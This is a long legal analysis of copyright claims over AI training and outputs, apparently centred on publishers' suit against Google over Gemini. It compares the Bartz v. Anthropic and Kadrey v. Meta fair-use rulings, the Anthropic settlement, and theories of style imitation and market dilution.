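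Copyright doesn't protect style, partly because writers learn by imitating other writers and many genres began with one author's approach. If Turow owned the approach of *Presumed Innocent*, he would have a claim against many other writers of legal thrillers.

The classic New York authority is *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). Anne Nichols wrote *Abie's Irish Rose*, a play about the marriage of a Jewish man and an Irish Catholic woman, and Universal made a film about a similar couple. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, agreed that copyright must cover more than the literal text, since a plagiarist could otherwise escape by changing a few words. But any play can be described at many levels of generality, from its full dialogue to a one-line summary, and above some level the description covers only unprotected ideas. Hand thought nobody could ever fix the exact boundary.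 The two stories shared quarrelling fathers, a marriage between their children, grandchildren and a reconciliation, which Hand found too general for Nichols to own.

Style fits this scale only roughly, because a writer can use the same voice for a completely different plot. Still, the description of Lomax's supposed approach, "Warns readers about the crowds, then tells them how to avoid them," is general enough to fit hundreds of guidebooks.

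### When a shared style helped prove infringement

The hard case is *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1987), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, where the publishers have sued. Saul Steinberg drew a famous *New Yorker* cover that shows the world as a self-absorbed Manhattanite might see it, with a few city blocks in detail and everything beyond the Hudson reduced to a few strips and bumps. Columbia's poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* used a similar view facing the opposite way, towards Moscow.

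Judge Louis Stanton ruled for Steinberg on infringement without a trial. He wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'", and he gave weight to the sketchy, whimsical drawing in both pictures. Read alone, that reasoning seems to let an artist own a style.

However, Columbia had taken much more than a style. Stanton found that many details in the two pictures could be mistaken for one another, including water towers, cars, a red sign and the shapes and windows of individual buildings. Both pictures also showed a view down a wide street, across two avenues, to a river. Steinberg had no claim to the idea of a self-centred map or to whimsical drawing in general. He won because Columbia's poster combined a similar style with a similar composition and many of the same details.

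*Steinberg* helps the plaintiffs when Gemini imitates a voice and also takes specific content. The Snicket text has the original's characters, town and first three sentences, so a judge could count the similar voice as one more likeness. The Watkins Glen text has no copied details for the style to reinforce. The analogy from drawing to prose is also imperfect, because a drawing's style is in the lines that copyright protects, while a writer can keep another's tone and rhythm and replace every sentence.

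### Where voice becomes character, plot or wording

The harbour pilot novel from the first part of this report shows roughly where the boundaries lie. Suppose it has a weary first-person narrator, short sentences and a lot of nautical slang:

| What the new book takes | Does copyright protect it? |
|---|---|
| The weary tone, short sentences and slang | No |
| The idea of a harbour pilot who smuggles letters | No |
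| The same pilot, with the same name, history and habits | Probably, if the original made the character distinctive enough |
| The same sequence of betrayals, storms and arrests | Yes, if it is detailed and not standard for a sea story |
| The same sentences, or close paraphrases of striking images | Yes, unless the borrowing is trivial |

For plot and character, courts often use a definition by the law professor Zechariah Chafee. *Rucker v. Fasano et al* notes that the Second Circuit quoted it in *Williams v. Crichton* (1996). Chafee thought copyright covers a work's pattern, meaning the order of its events and "the development of the interplay of characters". In *Williams*, an author of children's dinosaur books sued over *Jurassic Park*. The court ruled that electrified fences, automated tours and uniformed workers follow naturally from the idea of a dinosaur zoo, so anyone may use them.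 Lawyers call such stock elements *scènes à faire*.

Voice is hardest to separate from protected material in first-person fiction, because the voice belongs to a character. When Judge Deborah Batts compared the unauthorised sequel in *Salinger v. Colting* with *The Catcher in the Rye*, the similarities she noted included the narrator's slang, his digressions and his assurances that he is telling the truth. These features of style are also a large part of Holden Caulfield's character. Turow can make the same argument about Rusty Sabich, who again narrates in Gemini's sequel to *Presumed Innocent*, but that argument wouldn't be available if Gemini gave a similar voice to a new, unrelated lawyer.

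Copyright can also protect distinctive wording from close paraphrase. In *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), the Second Circuit blocked a biography that closely paraphrased vivid passages from Salinger's unpublished letters. An imitation that reproduces an author's best images with small changes could therefore infringe. Copyright is less likely to protect ordinary figures of speech. In July 2026 a Florida judge dismissed a poet's $25 million suit against Taylor Swift, partly because the poetry consisted of generic ideas and metaphors, according to Law360's *Taylor Swift Sends Poet's $25M IP Suit To The Dismissed Dept*.

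A long dispute over romantic fantasy novels shows how strictly a New York judge may apply these rules. Lynne Freeman, an unpublished author, accused Tracy Wolff, who had the same agent, of taking major parts of the *Crave* series from Freeman's manuscripts. Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) explains that the court assumed Wolff's side had access to the manuscripts, so it had to decide only whether the works were substantially similar. SDNY Blog's *After Reading 6,000 Pages of Romantasy Fiction, Judge McMahon Dismisses Suit* reports that Judge Colleen McMahon read the 6,000 pages in eight weeks. In her 157-page *Decision and Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), McMahon ruled for Wolff and the other defendants. She found that the similarities between the books were genre tropes and stock scenes.

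Bricker's *Copyright Infringement and Substantial Similarity*, a law firm's commentary, stresses that McMahon had to compare the works themselves, not the parties' summaries of them. A list of parallels can make two books look more alike than they are. The need to compare full texts also limits what Judge Stein's refusal to dismiss the authors' claims over ChatGPT's summaries and sequels can show. As Naraghi explains in *Courts Decline to Short-Circuit AI Copyright Claims*, Stein considered similarity too dependent on the facts to settle so early, whereas McMahon had the full texts and was ruling at summary judgment.

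### Hachette's win over its own book covers

Hachette benefited from these limits as a defendant two days before it sued Google. Robert Santora, a freelance artist who had made covers for ten novels by Sandra Brown, claimed that Hachette had used AI to create derivative covers from his artwork, as Weld reported in *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations* (2025).

His argument was partly about style. According to *Romancing the AI*, a note on the case by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, he accused Hachette of borrowing the "look and feel" of his covers, including Brown's name in large sans-serif letters. The firm expected him to have difficulty because nobody owns large lettering or a sleek, modern design. Copyright can protect a specific combination of layout, composition, colour and lettering, but the new covers would infringe only if they copied that combination.

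On 8 July 2026 a New York federal judge dismissed the claims. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that they failed because Santora had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers. The "For Now" in the title suggests that he may be able to try again, and Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) adds that he can appeal.

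It isn't clear that AI was involved in making the covers. Hachette said its own human designers made them. Plagiarism Today found only one mention of AI in Santora's original complaint, as an example of a technique Hachette might have used. The question hardly mattered in the end, because a cover that copies no protected expression doesn't infringe copyright, whether a person or AI made it.

Hachette isn't necessarily being inconsistent in suing Google, because Santora sued over finished covers and had to show that they were similar to his, while the publishers are suing over copies that Google made before Gemini generated any output. But the publishers' theory would also have given Santora a better case if he could have proved that Hachette put his artwork into an AI system without permission. He could have sued over that copying and, if Hachette had pleaded fair use, cited the lookalike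 covers as market harm even though they didn't infringe.

### How the plaintiffs try to get around the problem

The publishers' argument therefore doesn't require anyone to own a style. Applied to Lomax, the argument is that Google copied her Glacier guide without permission, that this copying lets Gemini write guides that sound like her, and that some readers will use these instead of buying Moon guides. Those lost sales would count against fair use even if every sentence Gemini writes is lawful.

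The plaintiffs support their wider argument about AI-generated works flooding the market by quoting the 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* says the judge wrote a "roadmap" for authors in that ruling. In September 2026, Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the theory of harm from competing AI-generated works as "unsettled". The US Copyright Office has accepted a version of this theory for imitations of style, while agreeing that copyright doesn't protect style as such.

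Style mimicry is in one way a better basis for this argument than the general flood of AI books, because it more closely connects the copying of a particular author's books with harm to that author. Gemini could perhaps write a passable seaside mystery without having trained on any of the plaintiffs' novels, since the conventions of the genre are everywhere. It would probably struggle to imitate Turow well without having processed much of his writing. People who ask for an imitation of Turow are also likely to buy his novels.

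The plaintiffs would still have to prove the connection. Gemini might have learned some of Lomax's style from lawful excerpts, interviews or Hachette's marketing. The most direct test would be to train one model with her books and another without them, then compare their imitations. At Gemini's scale, this would be extremely expensive. Smaller experiments can show whether it is plausible that training on an author's books helps a model imitate that author, but they can't show what happened to sales of the Glacier guide.

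Another problem is that the fourth factor concerns the market for the work Google copied, while a writer's style runs through many books. If readers use Gemini instead of buying Lomax's next book, she and Hachette lose money, but the Glacier guide may sell as well as before. The plaintiffs would need to show that imitations reduce sales of existing books, or persuade the court to count harm to an author's future work.

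The argument also covers only a small part of the proposed class, because it works best for authors whom people would ask for by name. Very few people ask a chatbot for a liver cancer review in the style of a particular oncologist, so the argument does little to help Elsevier. It is similarly weak for most of the millions of books that the plaintiffs say Google copied.

### Publicity rights and false endorsement

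Two other areas of law protect an author's identity, and the plaintiffs plead neither. One is the right of publicity, which is mainly state law. New York, for example, restricts using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without consent. "Voice" here means the sound of someone speaking or singing. Bette Midler won a case in California over a car advertisement that used a singer who imitated her, but extending that protection to the way someone writes would expand it considerably.

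A false endorsement claim arises under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which prohibits uses of a name that are likely to mislead people about who sponsored or approved a product. Such a claim could help Lomax if someone sold the Watkins Glen text under her name, and Hachette might have a trademark claim over the words "Moon Guide". False endorsement would also fit the plaintiffs' worry that readers will mistake Gemini's sequel for Turow's own work. But a person who asks Gemini for an imitation knows where it came from. Confusion would arise only if someone passed the text on under the author's name, and the most obvious defendant would then be that person, not Google.

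Neither claim would help much against an imitation published under a different name, like the book with the leftover prompt. Both would also be awkward to bring in this lawsuit, because the right of publicity belongs to the author and not the publisher and varies from state to state, and confusion depends on how someone presented a particular text. A class action based on Google's copying avoids these differences.

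## What did the Anthropic and Meta rulings say about competing works?

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training with copyrighted books in June 2025, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta* on 25 June. Both held at summary judgment that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, but they disagreed about market dilution, meaning sales lost to new, non-infringing works. Alsup thought these lost sales don't count as harm. Chhabria thought they would often be enough to defeat fair use, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented no meaningful evidence of them.

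### How Alsup divided the Anthropic case

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in August 2024. According to Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it began buying millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the pirated and scanned files in a permanent "research library", from which its engineers chose books for training.

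Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single use, training. Alsup counted three uses and judged them separately:

- **Training.** This was fair use, and Alsup called it transformative, "spectacularly so".
- **Scanning the print books.** This was also fair use, but for a narrower reason. Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and then destroyed, and there was no evidence that anyone outside the company received it.
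- **Keeping a library of pirated books.** This was not fair use. Anthropic kept the files even when it had decided never to train on them, so Alsup did not accept training as the excuse.

He ordered a trial on the pirated library and the damages for it.

On training, Alsup mainly compared Anthropic's models to a person who reads books and then writes new ones. He called it "unthinkable" to make readers pay each time they remembered a book or drew on it in their own writing. He accepted that Anthropic wanted the authors' books for their good writing as well as their facts. He also assumed, as the authors argued, that the models had memorised the books almost word for word.

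These assumptions didn't help the authors, because they never alleged that Claude had given users an infringing copy of their work. Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public. Alsup stressed this point repeatedly, writing that infringing outputs would have made it "a different case". The publishers suing Google do allege such outputs, so his ruling is less of an obstacle for them than its result suggests.

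The authors also said that Anthropic had trained its models to absorb the creative elements of their books. Alsup answered that Claude had not reproduced "even one author's identifiable expressive style", and he only assumed for the sake of argument that copyright could protect such a style. In his view, Claude had distilled its grammar, composition and style from thousands of works, and a person who memorised the modern classics and then emulated a blend of them would not infringe copyright. He therefore didn't have to consider a model that imitates one named author on request. He cited Section 102(b) and *Nichols*, so he would probably have been unsympathetic to a claim over style alone, but he didn't decide that question.

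### The schoolchildren comparison

The authors argued that training would cause an explosion of rival works, such as alternative accounts of the events in their non-fiction. Alsup assumed that this was true but held that it made no difference. He thought the authors might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would have the same effect. He wrote that the Copyright Act aims to encourage original works and "not to protect authors against competition".

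Alsup dealt with the issue in one paragraph and cited one case, *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade had copied Sega's code to learn how to make games that would run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, did not count competition from those games against Accolade. *Bartz* differs because Accolade copied the code to learn its functional requirements, which copyright doesn't protect, while Alsup had accepted that Anthropic chose books for their expression. He didn't explain why the *Sega* rule should still apply.

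The comparison with schoolchildren is a good answer to the idea that all competition is harm. If a teacher photocopied a novel for a class without permission, the publisher could complain about lost sales of that novel, but hardly about the novels the pupils wrote twenty years later. But the comparison doesn't address quantity. A class of thirty might eventually produce one novelist, who would need months or years to write each book.

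Alsup also rejected the authors' claim to lost licence fees. The evidence could support either side on whether a market for AI training licences would develop, so he assumed it would, but he held that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to exploit that market.

Alsup readily found market harm from the pirated library, because each pirated file had displaced demand for a book "copy for copy". Anthropic replied that losing one sale per book was too small a harm to matter. Alsup answered that the fourth factor requires a judge to imagine the conduct becoming generally acceptable, and that publishers would lose far more than one sale if anyone with a vaguely transformative plan could take books for free.

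### The $1.5 billion settlement

The trial never took place. Anthropic and the authors agreed to settle in August 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before costs and fees. By April 2026, copyright owners had claimed 91.3% of the books.

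Both sides had reasons to avoid a trial. Statutory damages for that many books could have ranged from about $360 million, at $750 each, to more than $72 billion, at the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. The authors could have lost at trial or on appeal, and Anthropic had already asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to challenge the class action.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million. It quotes the novelist Courtney Milan, who calculates that this leaves $3,127 for each claimed book, which author and publisher split equally if their contract is still in force. In November the administrators said on their website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, that they expected to send the first payments, about 70% of each award, in the week of 23 November.

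Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training, so the $3,000 mainly reflects the risk of a trial over piracy, not what AI competition costs an author. In return for the money, class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. A novelist who took the money could therefore still sue if Claude produced a close imitation of her book.

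The settlement also explains why no appeals court reviewed the training ruling. The authors had lost on that question, so they had the reason to appeal, but they gave up their past training claims when they settled. The appeals that followed are mostly about money, and the Ninth Circuit could resolve them without addressing fair use. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports on an appeal by two law firms that want a share of the fees. According to Writer Beware, a class member has also appealed over the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees.

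Copyright owners who opted out of the settlement can raise the training question again. Martínez-Olguín counted 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 books, and about 100 of the authors and publishers who opted out have since filed their own lawsuits.

### Why two of the theories against Meta failed

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* were thirteen authors, mostly well-known novelists but also including the comedian Sarah Silverman. Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how Meta first tried to license books for its Llama models and discussed spending up to $100 million. Meta found that publishers often didn't hold the necessary rights, and only one publisher quoted a price. After the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta used pirated collections instead.

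Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative. People read novels for entertainment or education, but they can use Llama to edit an email, translate a passage or write code. Because Meta's position on the first factor was so strong, he thought the authors could succeed only by winning "decisively" on the fourth.

On the first fair use factor, the authors argued that Llama just repackaged their books, citing evidence that Meta had trained it to emulate certain writers. Chhabria answered that, at most, Meta wanted Llama to be able to write in certain styles, which copyright doesn't protect. In a footnote, though, he wrote that if a company designed a model to write works competing with those it was trained on, the training could be less transformative, even if the new works weren't substantially similar to the old ones. The footnote gives the publishers a reason to argue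 for the stronger reading of paragraph 8 of their complaint, which is that Google designed Gemini to imitate particular authors.

Chhabria then considered three theories of market harm. The first was regurgitation. Meta had given Llama extra training to stop it from repeating memorised text. Meta's expert tried prompts designed to defeat this training, and no version of Llama produced more than 50 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks) from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert could get 50 tokens from the version most prone to regurgitation, but only in 60% of tests. She conceded that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

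Fifty tokens is two or three sentences, whereas the Second Circuit had allowed Google Books to show snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book. That court stressed that the snippets were scattered and that a continuous 16% would raise a very different question. Chhabria accepted that a model able to generate significant portions of a book, or text similar enough to infringe, would threaten the book's market, but the regurgitation theory failed because Llama had reproduced so little. The passage of Mankiw's textbook in the complaint against Google is about 220 words, several times longer than anything the experts extracted from Llama.

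The authors relied mainly on the second theory, lost licence fees. Each said they would consider licensing their books for AI training, though no AI company had asked them. The two sides disputed whether a licensing market existed, but Chhabria held that it didn't matter. To avoid circular reasoning, courts ignore lost fees for transformative uses.

Judges in New York may follow this part of the ruling, because Chhabria relied partly on a Second Circuit decision, *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). Alsup had come to the same conclusion. But the rule applies only to transformative uses, so the publishers could still claim lost fees if they persuaded a judge that Google's copying wasn't transformative.

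### Chhabria's argument for market dilution

The third theory, market dilution, was largely Chhabria's own. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) reports that he repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI-generated content could flood the market. The plaintiffs had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment.

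Chhabria started from the view that copyright exists to preserve people's incentive to create. Somebody with a language model can produce a book with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity, then sell it or give it away. If a reader buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person, the model's novel has substituted for the person's, whether or not it copied anything. In *Campbell* the Supreme Court said that substitution is the only harm that counts under the fourth factor, and he saw no reason to limit this to direct substitution.

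Meta objected that courts had never counted competition from lawful works as market harm. Chhabria replied that they had rarely needed to, because the usual case involves a single new work, which can only slightly affect sales of the original if it isn't similar enough to infringe. Earlier digital tools such as Google Books could at most give people access to the original works. A language model can generate "literally millions" of new works, and Chhabria thought this difference in scale made dilution highly relevant.

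Meta also relied on *Sega*, the case Alsup had cited. Chhabria distinguished it because Accolade's games hadn't benefited from any creative expression in Sega's code, whereas Llama does benefit from the expression in books. Meta said that its models only learn statistics about word order, word choice and syntax, but Chhabria reasoned that authors express themselves through these. He contrasted Llama with the Google Books search tool, which would have worked equally well on books full of gibberish. His reasoning directly contradicts Google's policy paper, which calls training a "non-expressive use". Alsup, however, found fair use even while accepting that expression was what Anthropic wanted.

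Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching children to write. He called it "inapt" because using books to teach children is "not remotely like" using them to build a product with which one person could generate countless competing works. He also accused Alsup of "blowing off" the most important fair use factor, market harm.

Chhabria is right that the scale is different, but he didn't say how much competition turns lawful rivalry into harm. He also counted the ability to produce so much new writing in Meta's favour. Under the first factor, he compared Meta with a professor who copies a book for a student, and thought Meta had the better case because a tool that anyone can use could "exponentially multiply creative expression". The same ability thus makes training both more transformative and more harmful. That isn't a contradiction, since the factors cover different issues,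 but the result depends heavily on how a judge weighs them, and Chhabria gave priority to the fourth, market harm.

### Which books he thought were exposed

Chhabria didn't expect every book to suffer equally. He gave examples throughout the order:

| More exposed | Less exposed |
|---|---|
| Typical romance and spy novels | Classics such as *The Catcher in the Rye* |
| Lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson | Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* |
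| Gardening books and similar non-fiction | Memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them (he was less sure here) |
| News and magazine articles | |
| New authors, including "the next Agatha Christie" | Agatha Christie |

Two ideas explain most of Chhabria's guesses: readers who want a particular author won't accept a substitute, and readers who want information care less about who wrote it. By that reasoning, Hachette's Moon travel guides are more exposed to competition from AI than Turow's novels are. However, Chhabria cited no sales figures for any of these guesses and acknowledged that his general remarks rested largely on his own understanding of the technology.

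The guesses also fit poorly with the publishers' allegations about style. Imitation on request mainly affects authors people would ask for by name, the ones Chhabria thought safest. He considered readers who choose between a Christie novel and an unrelated AI mystery, but he didn't discuss readers who want something like Christie and would accept a good imitation. If there are many such readers, well-known authors may have more to lose than he supposed.

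### What to compare the losses with

Chhabria thought the harm should be measured against a world in which language models exist but companies haven't trained them on copyrighted books. This could considerably reduce the harm attributed to the copying. Suppose that AI-written novels reduce a romance author's sales by 1,000 a year, and that models trained only on older, public-domain books would have reduced them by 700. The copying would then account for only the remaining 300. Chhabria expected the difference to be substantial, because he saw plenty of evidence in the case that training on books improves a model's creativity and its ability to write long texts.

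The comparison depends heavily on whether the imaginary model lacks all copyrighted books or only the plaintiff's. Removing one romance novel from a training set of millions would hardly change what the model can write, so almost no author could show harm under the narrower comparison. Chhabria first described the broader one. Later, when listing the gaps in the evidence, he asked about a world in which developers couldn't copy "those books", which might mean only the thirteen authors' own. The broader version seems more consistent with the fourth factor, under which courts consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did.

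### Why the authors lost on dilution

Meta offered expert evidence that the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 had no discernible short-term effect on sales of the authors' books or other books in the training data.

This is limited evidence that training does no harm. A short period after the release couldn't capture a slow build-up of AI-written books. Meta had also released two earlier versions of Llama in 2023, so sales before April 2024 don't show what sales would have been without any Llama. Comparing sales before and after a release also doesn't separate the effect of training on copyrighted books from the effect of the model as a whole, a distinction Chhabria considered essential. He acknowledged that Meta hadn't conclusively ruled out future harm.

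But the authors offered almost nothing in reply. They referred briefly to an expert report that cited articles about AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Chhabria said that this left four questions open:

1. Could Llama write such books, or did they come from other models?
2. Did the AI-written books compete with these plaintiffs' books, such as Silverman's memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's study of domestic violence?
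3. How many sales did they take, and was the number likely to grow?
4. How much of the threat came from training on copyrighted books?

Although Meta had the burden of proving fair use, these gaps counted against the authors. Chhabria held that the fourth factor favours a defendant who produces evidence of no harm if the plaintiff offers no empirical evidence to the contrary.

The authors asked Chhabria to infer the harm instead, citing *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), where the Second Circuit found it "self-evident" that free digital copies of publishers' books would hurt sales, although the publishers had offered no sales data. Chhabria thought that inference was easy because readers could download the identical book. To infer dilution, he would have had to assume that Llama could write competing books, that people would use it to do so, that readers would buy those books instead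 of human-written ones, including these authors' own, and that training on copyrighted works had made Llama meaningfully better at writing them. He found each assumption possible or even likely but wasn't willing to make them all.

He therefore ruled for Meta, while admitting that his conclusion on market harm might be "in significant tension with reality". He said the issue would have gone to trial if the authors had offered any evidence of dilution that a jury could have accepted. Two days later, in the *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, he ruled that the authors' claim that Meta had removed copyright information from their books failed because the copying was fair use. The publishers' fourth count against Google could fail for the same reason.

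### Piracy and the claims still pending against Meta

The judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria said a court must consider a download in light of its ultimate purpose, and cited Alsup's order as an opposing view. Since Meta downloaded the books to train Llama, he found the downloading transformative too. He considered the lost sale of a copy to Meta too minor to change the outcome.

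The facts account for part of the difference. Anthropic kept pirated books that it had decided not to train on, while there was no evidence that Meta had downloaded books for anything except training and related tests. Under Chhabria's ruling, Meta's downloads could have weighed against fair use if they had brought the pirate sites advertising revenue or otherwise helped the sites, but the authors had no evidence that they did.

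Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users typically upload pieces of a file while downloading it. The authors say that Meta therefore distributed their books to others, and the fair use ruling didn't cover that claim. MLex reports that Chhabria has since allowed them to add a claim that Meta helped others infringe. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* describes a March 2026 timetable under which the authors' next summary judgment brief is due on 11 December 2026 and the hearing is on 25 February 2027. Parties can usually appeal only after a judge has resolved every claim, so the Ninth Circuit may not review the training ruling for some time.

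### What the judges decided and what they said in passing

A court's holding is what it had to decide to reach its result, and its other remarks are dicta. The most quoted parts of *Kadrey* are dicta. Chhabria wrote that training without permission will be illegal "in many circumstances" and that plaintiffs with better evidence will often win, but he could have ruled for Meta without saying either. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) described his prediction about most AI training as dicta on the day he made it.

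His acceptance of dilution as a legal theory is arguably dicta as well. He rejected Meta's argument that such harm never counts, but Meta would have won even if he had accepted it. In the published version of the ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the editors at Thomson Reuters list five holdings, which cover the four factors and the overall finding of fair use. The list doesn't include market dilution as a recognised harm, though it isn't part of the ruling itself. He did decide that Meta's use was highly transformative, that lost licence fees for such a use don't count, and that these authors had too little evidence of any other harm.

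Alsup's rejection of dilution has a better claim to be a holding. He assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing works, so he could find that the fourth factor favoured Anthropic only by deciding that such competition didn't count. He might still have found fair use if that factor had gone the other way, because he thought the first factor favoured Anthropic so strongly. His harshest remark about piracy, however, was dictum. He doubted that anyone could justify pirating a lawfully available book, even to use it immediately for training, but said he didn't need to decide the case on that rule.

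### Whom the rulings bind

*Kadrey* bound only the thirteen authors because Chhabria had never certified a class. They had hoped to represent all copyright owners whose works Meta used to train Llama, but Chhabria agreed to Meta's proposal that he rule on their individual claims first. A defendant who asks for this may win early and avoid the expense of a class action, but everyone else can still sue over the same conduct, as Chhabria pointed out. He said his ruling didn't establish that Meta's training was lawful, only that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and failed to gather evidence for the right one. Alsup also ruled on training before certifying a class, and the other authors' claims over past training ended through the settlement.

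Chhabria and Alsup are trial judges, so their rulings do not bind other judges, even in the same court. Chhabria could therefore reject Alsup's reasoning two days after Alsup published it, and a judge in New York can adopt whichever parts of the two rulings seem persuasive.

| Issue | *Bartz v. Anthropic* (Alsup) | *Kadrey v. Meta* (Chhabria) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative use | Training was "spectacularly" transformative | Training was highly transformative, but that doesn't settle fair use |
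| Market dilution | Doesn't count, even assuming an explosion of competing works | Counts and could often defeat fair use, but these authors had no meaningful evidence of it |
| Lost licence fees | Don't count, even if a market develops | Don't count where the use is transformative |
| Piracy | Keeping a pirated library was a separate use and not fair | Downloading for training shared its transformative purpose; claims over uploading continue |

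## How does the complaint answer those two rulings?

The publishers sued Google about a year after the two rulings, and their complaint quotes both judges. Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025) had questioned whether authors could yet use the roadmap in Chhabria's decision. Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs follow that roadmap in their allegations but supply little of the evidence that Chhabria found missing. That evidence will matter mainly at summary judgment.

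### Infringing outputs

Nobody in *Bartz* alleged that Claude had given users infringing text. Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in his order that Claude had produced nothing "traceable to Authors' works". The publishers chose the Mankiw passage, the Snicket imitation and the Turow sequel because a reader can trace each one to an author's work.

Alsup relied on the lack of infringing outputs under three of the four fair use factors. Under the first, he compared Anthropic's filters to the limits on snippets in Google Books. Under the third, he found copying whole books especially reasonable because none of their text reached the public. Under the fourth, he said infringing copies would make it a different case. A judge who adopts his reasoning would therefore have to reconsider all three factors if Gemini gives its users infringing text.

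It's less clear that the publishers would then win. Alsup said that authors could bring "such a case" if Claude's outputs ever became infringing. He may have meant only a claim about the outputs themselves, which would leave the training lawful. The publishers haven't brought that kind of claim against Google.

The Mankiw passage is longer than anything the experts in *Kadrey* got from Llama, and it was easier to obtain. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract memorised text, whereas the publishers asked for a section by its heading, which is closer to what a student might do. The passage is still a tiny part of the book. If the textbook has 400,000 words, the 220 or so that the plaintiffs print are about one in every 1,800, though the plaintiffs say these are only sample paragraphs from a longer output. Chhabria also noted that a short extract can matter if it is the heart of a work,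 but an introductory diagram probably isn't the heart of an economics textbook.

The *Wild Robot* story and the Turow sequel fit Chhabria's reasoning better, because he didn't require a model to recite a book if its output was similar enough to infringe. These examples are probably the publishers' biggest improvement on the 2025 cases, because both judges regard direct substitution as harm. The publishers can rely on them even if they lose the argument about dilution.

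### Market dilution

Unlike the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*, the publishers plead dilution as a separate harm in their complaint. In paragraph 118, they quote Chhabria's statement that no other use has "anything near the potential to flood the market with competing ...". They don't mention that he ruled for Meta.

A judge's general remark about AI training proves nothing about Gemini, but pleading dilution from the start gives the publishers a good basis for asking Google for relevant documents, such as records of how often people use Gemini to write books.

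The publishers also have a good answer to the first question Chhabria said the authors had left open, whether Llama could write competing books at all. He pointed out that a developer could prevent a model from producing anything book-length. Gemini's 23,000-word sequel is short for a novel, but it would make it hard for Google to argue that Gemini has such a limit.

### Licence fees

The publishers point to Google's existing content deals and say Google was fined €250 million abroad over its use of news content to train Gemini. That fine concerned commitments Google had made in 2022, not American copyright law.

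Both judges thought copyright owners had no right to fees for this kind of use even if a licensing market existed, so no number of licensing deals would change either ruling.

Existing deals could matter more in New York. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose scientists kept their own copies of journal articles. Alsup distinguished that case because its publishers had lost fees for a right that copyright reserved to them and that they were already licensing. Elsevier can claim the same position, since it also publishes journal articles and alleges that AI companies routinely pay for them. Google would presumably reply that the scientists kept their copies to read, which is what journal articles are for, whereas Gemini's training has a different purpose.

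### The acquisition counts as a fallback

The first two counts, over Google's own book services and its web scrapes, could succeed even if the arguments about style and dilution fail. The plaintiffs allege three times in the complaint that this copying infringed "regardless of any subsequent use of those copies in model training".

The publishers are relying on Alsup's distinction between Anthropic's pirated library and its training. A judge who makes the same distinction could find that training on Becky Lomax's Glacier guide was fair use, reject every argument about her style and the flood of AI books, and still hold that Google infringed by copying the guide into its AI data. If the publishers chose statutory damages, they wouldn't have to show that they lost any readers. The authors who sued Anthropic lost on training but still obtained $1.5 billion because of how the company acquired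 their books.

Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier and Turow had already used this approach in May 2026, when they sued Meta with Macmillan and McGraw Hill. They said in that complaint, excerpted in the press statement *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Meta and Zuckerberg* (2026), that harm also "occurs at the point of ingestion", when a company copies the works.

However, Alsup's ruling depended on Anthropic's general-purpose library, and the publishers mostly describe Google's copies as source material for training. That description helps Google under Chhabria's approach, because he judged a download by its ultimate purpose. He thought, for example, that it would almost certainly be fair use for a researcher to download books from a pirate library to write an article about pirate libraries.

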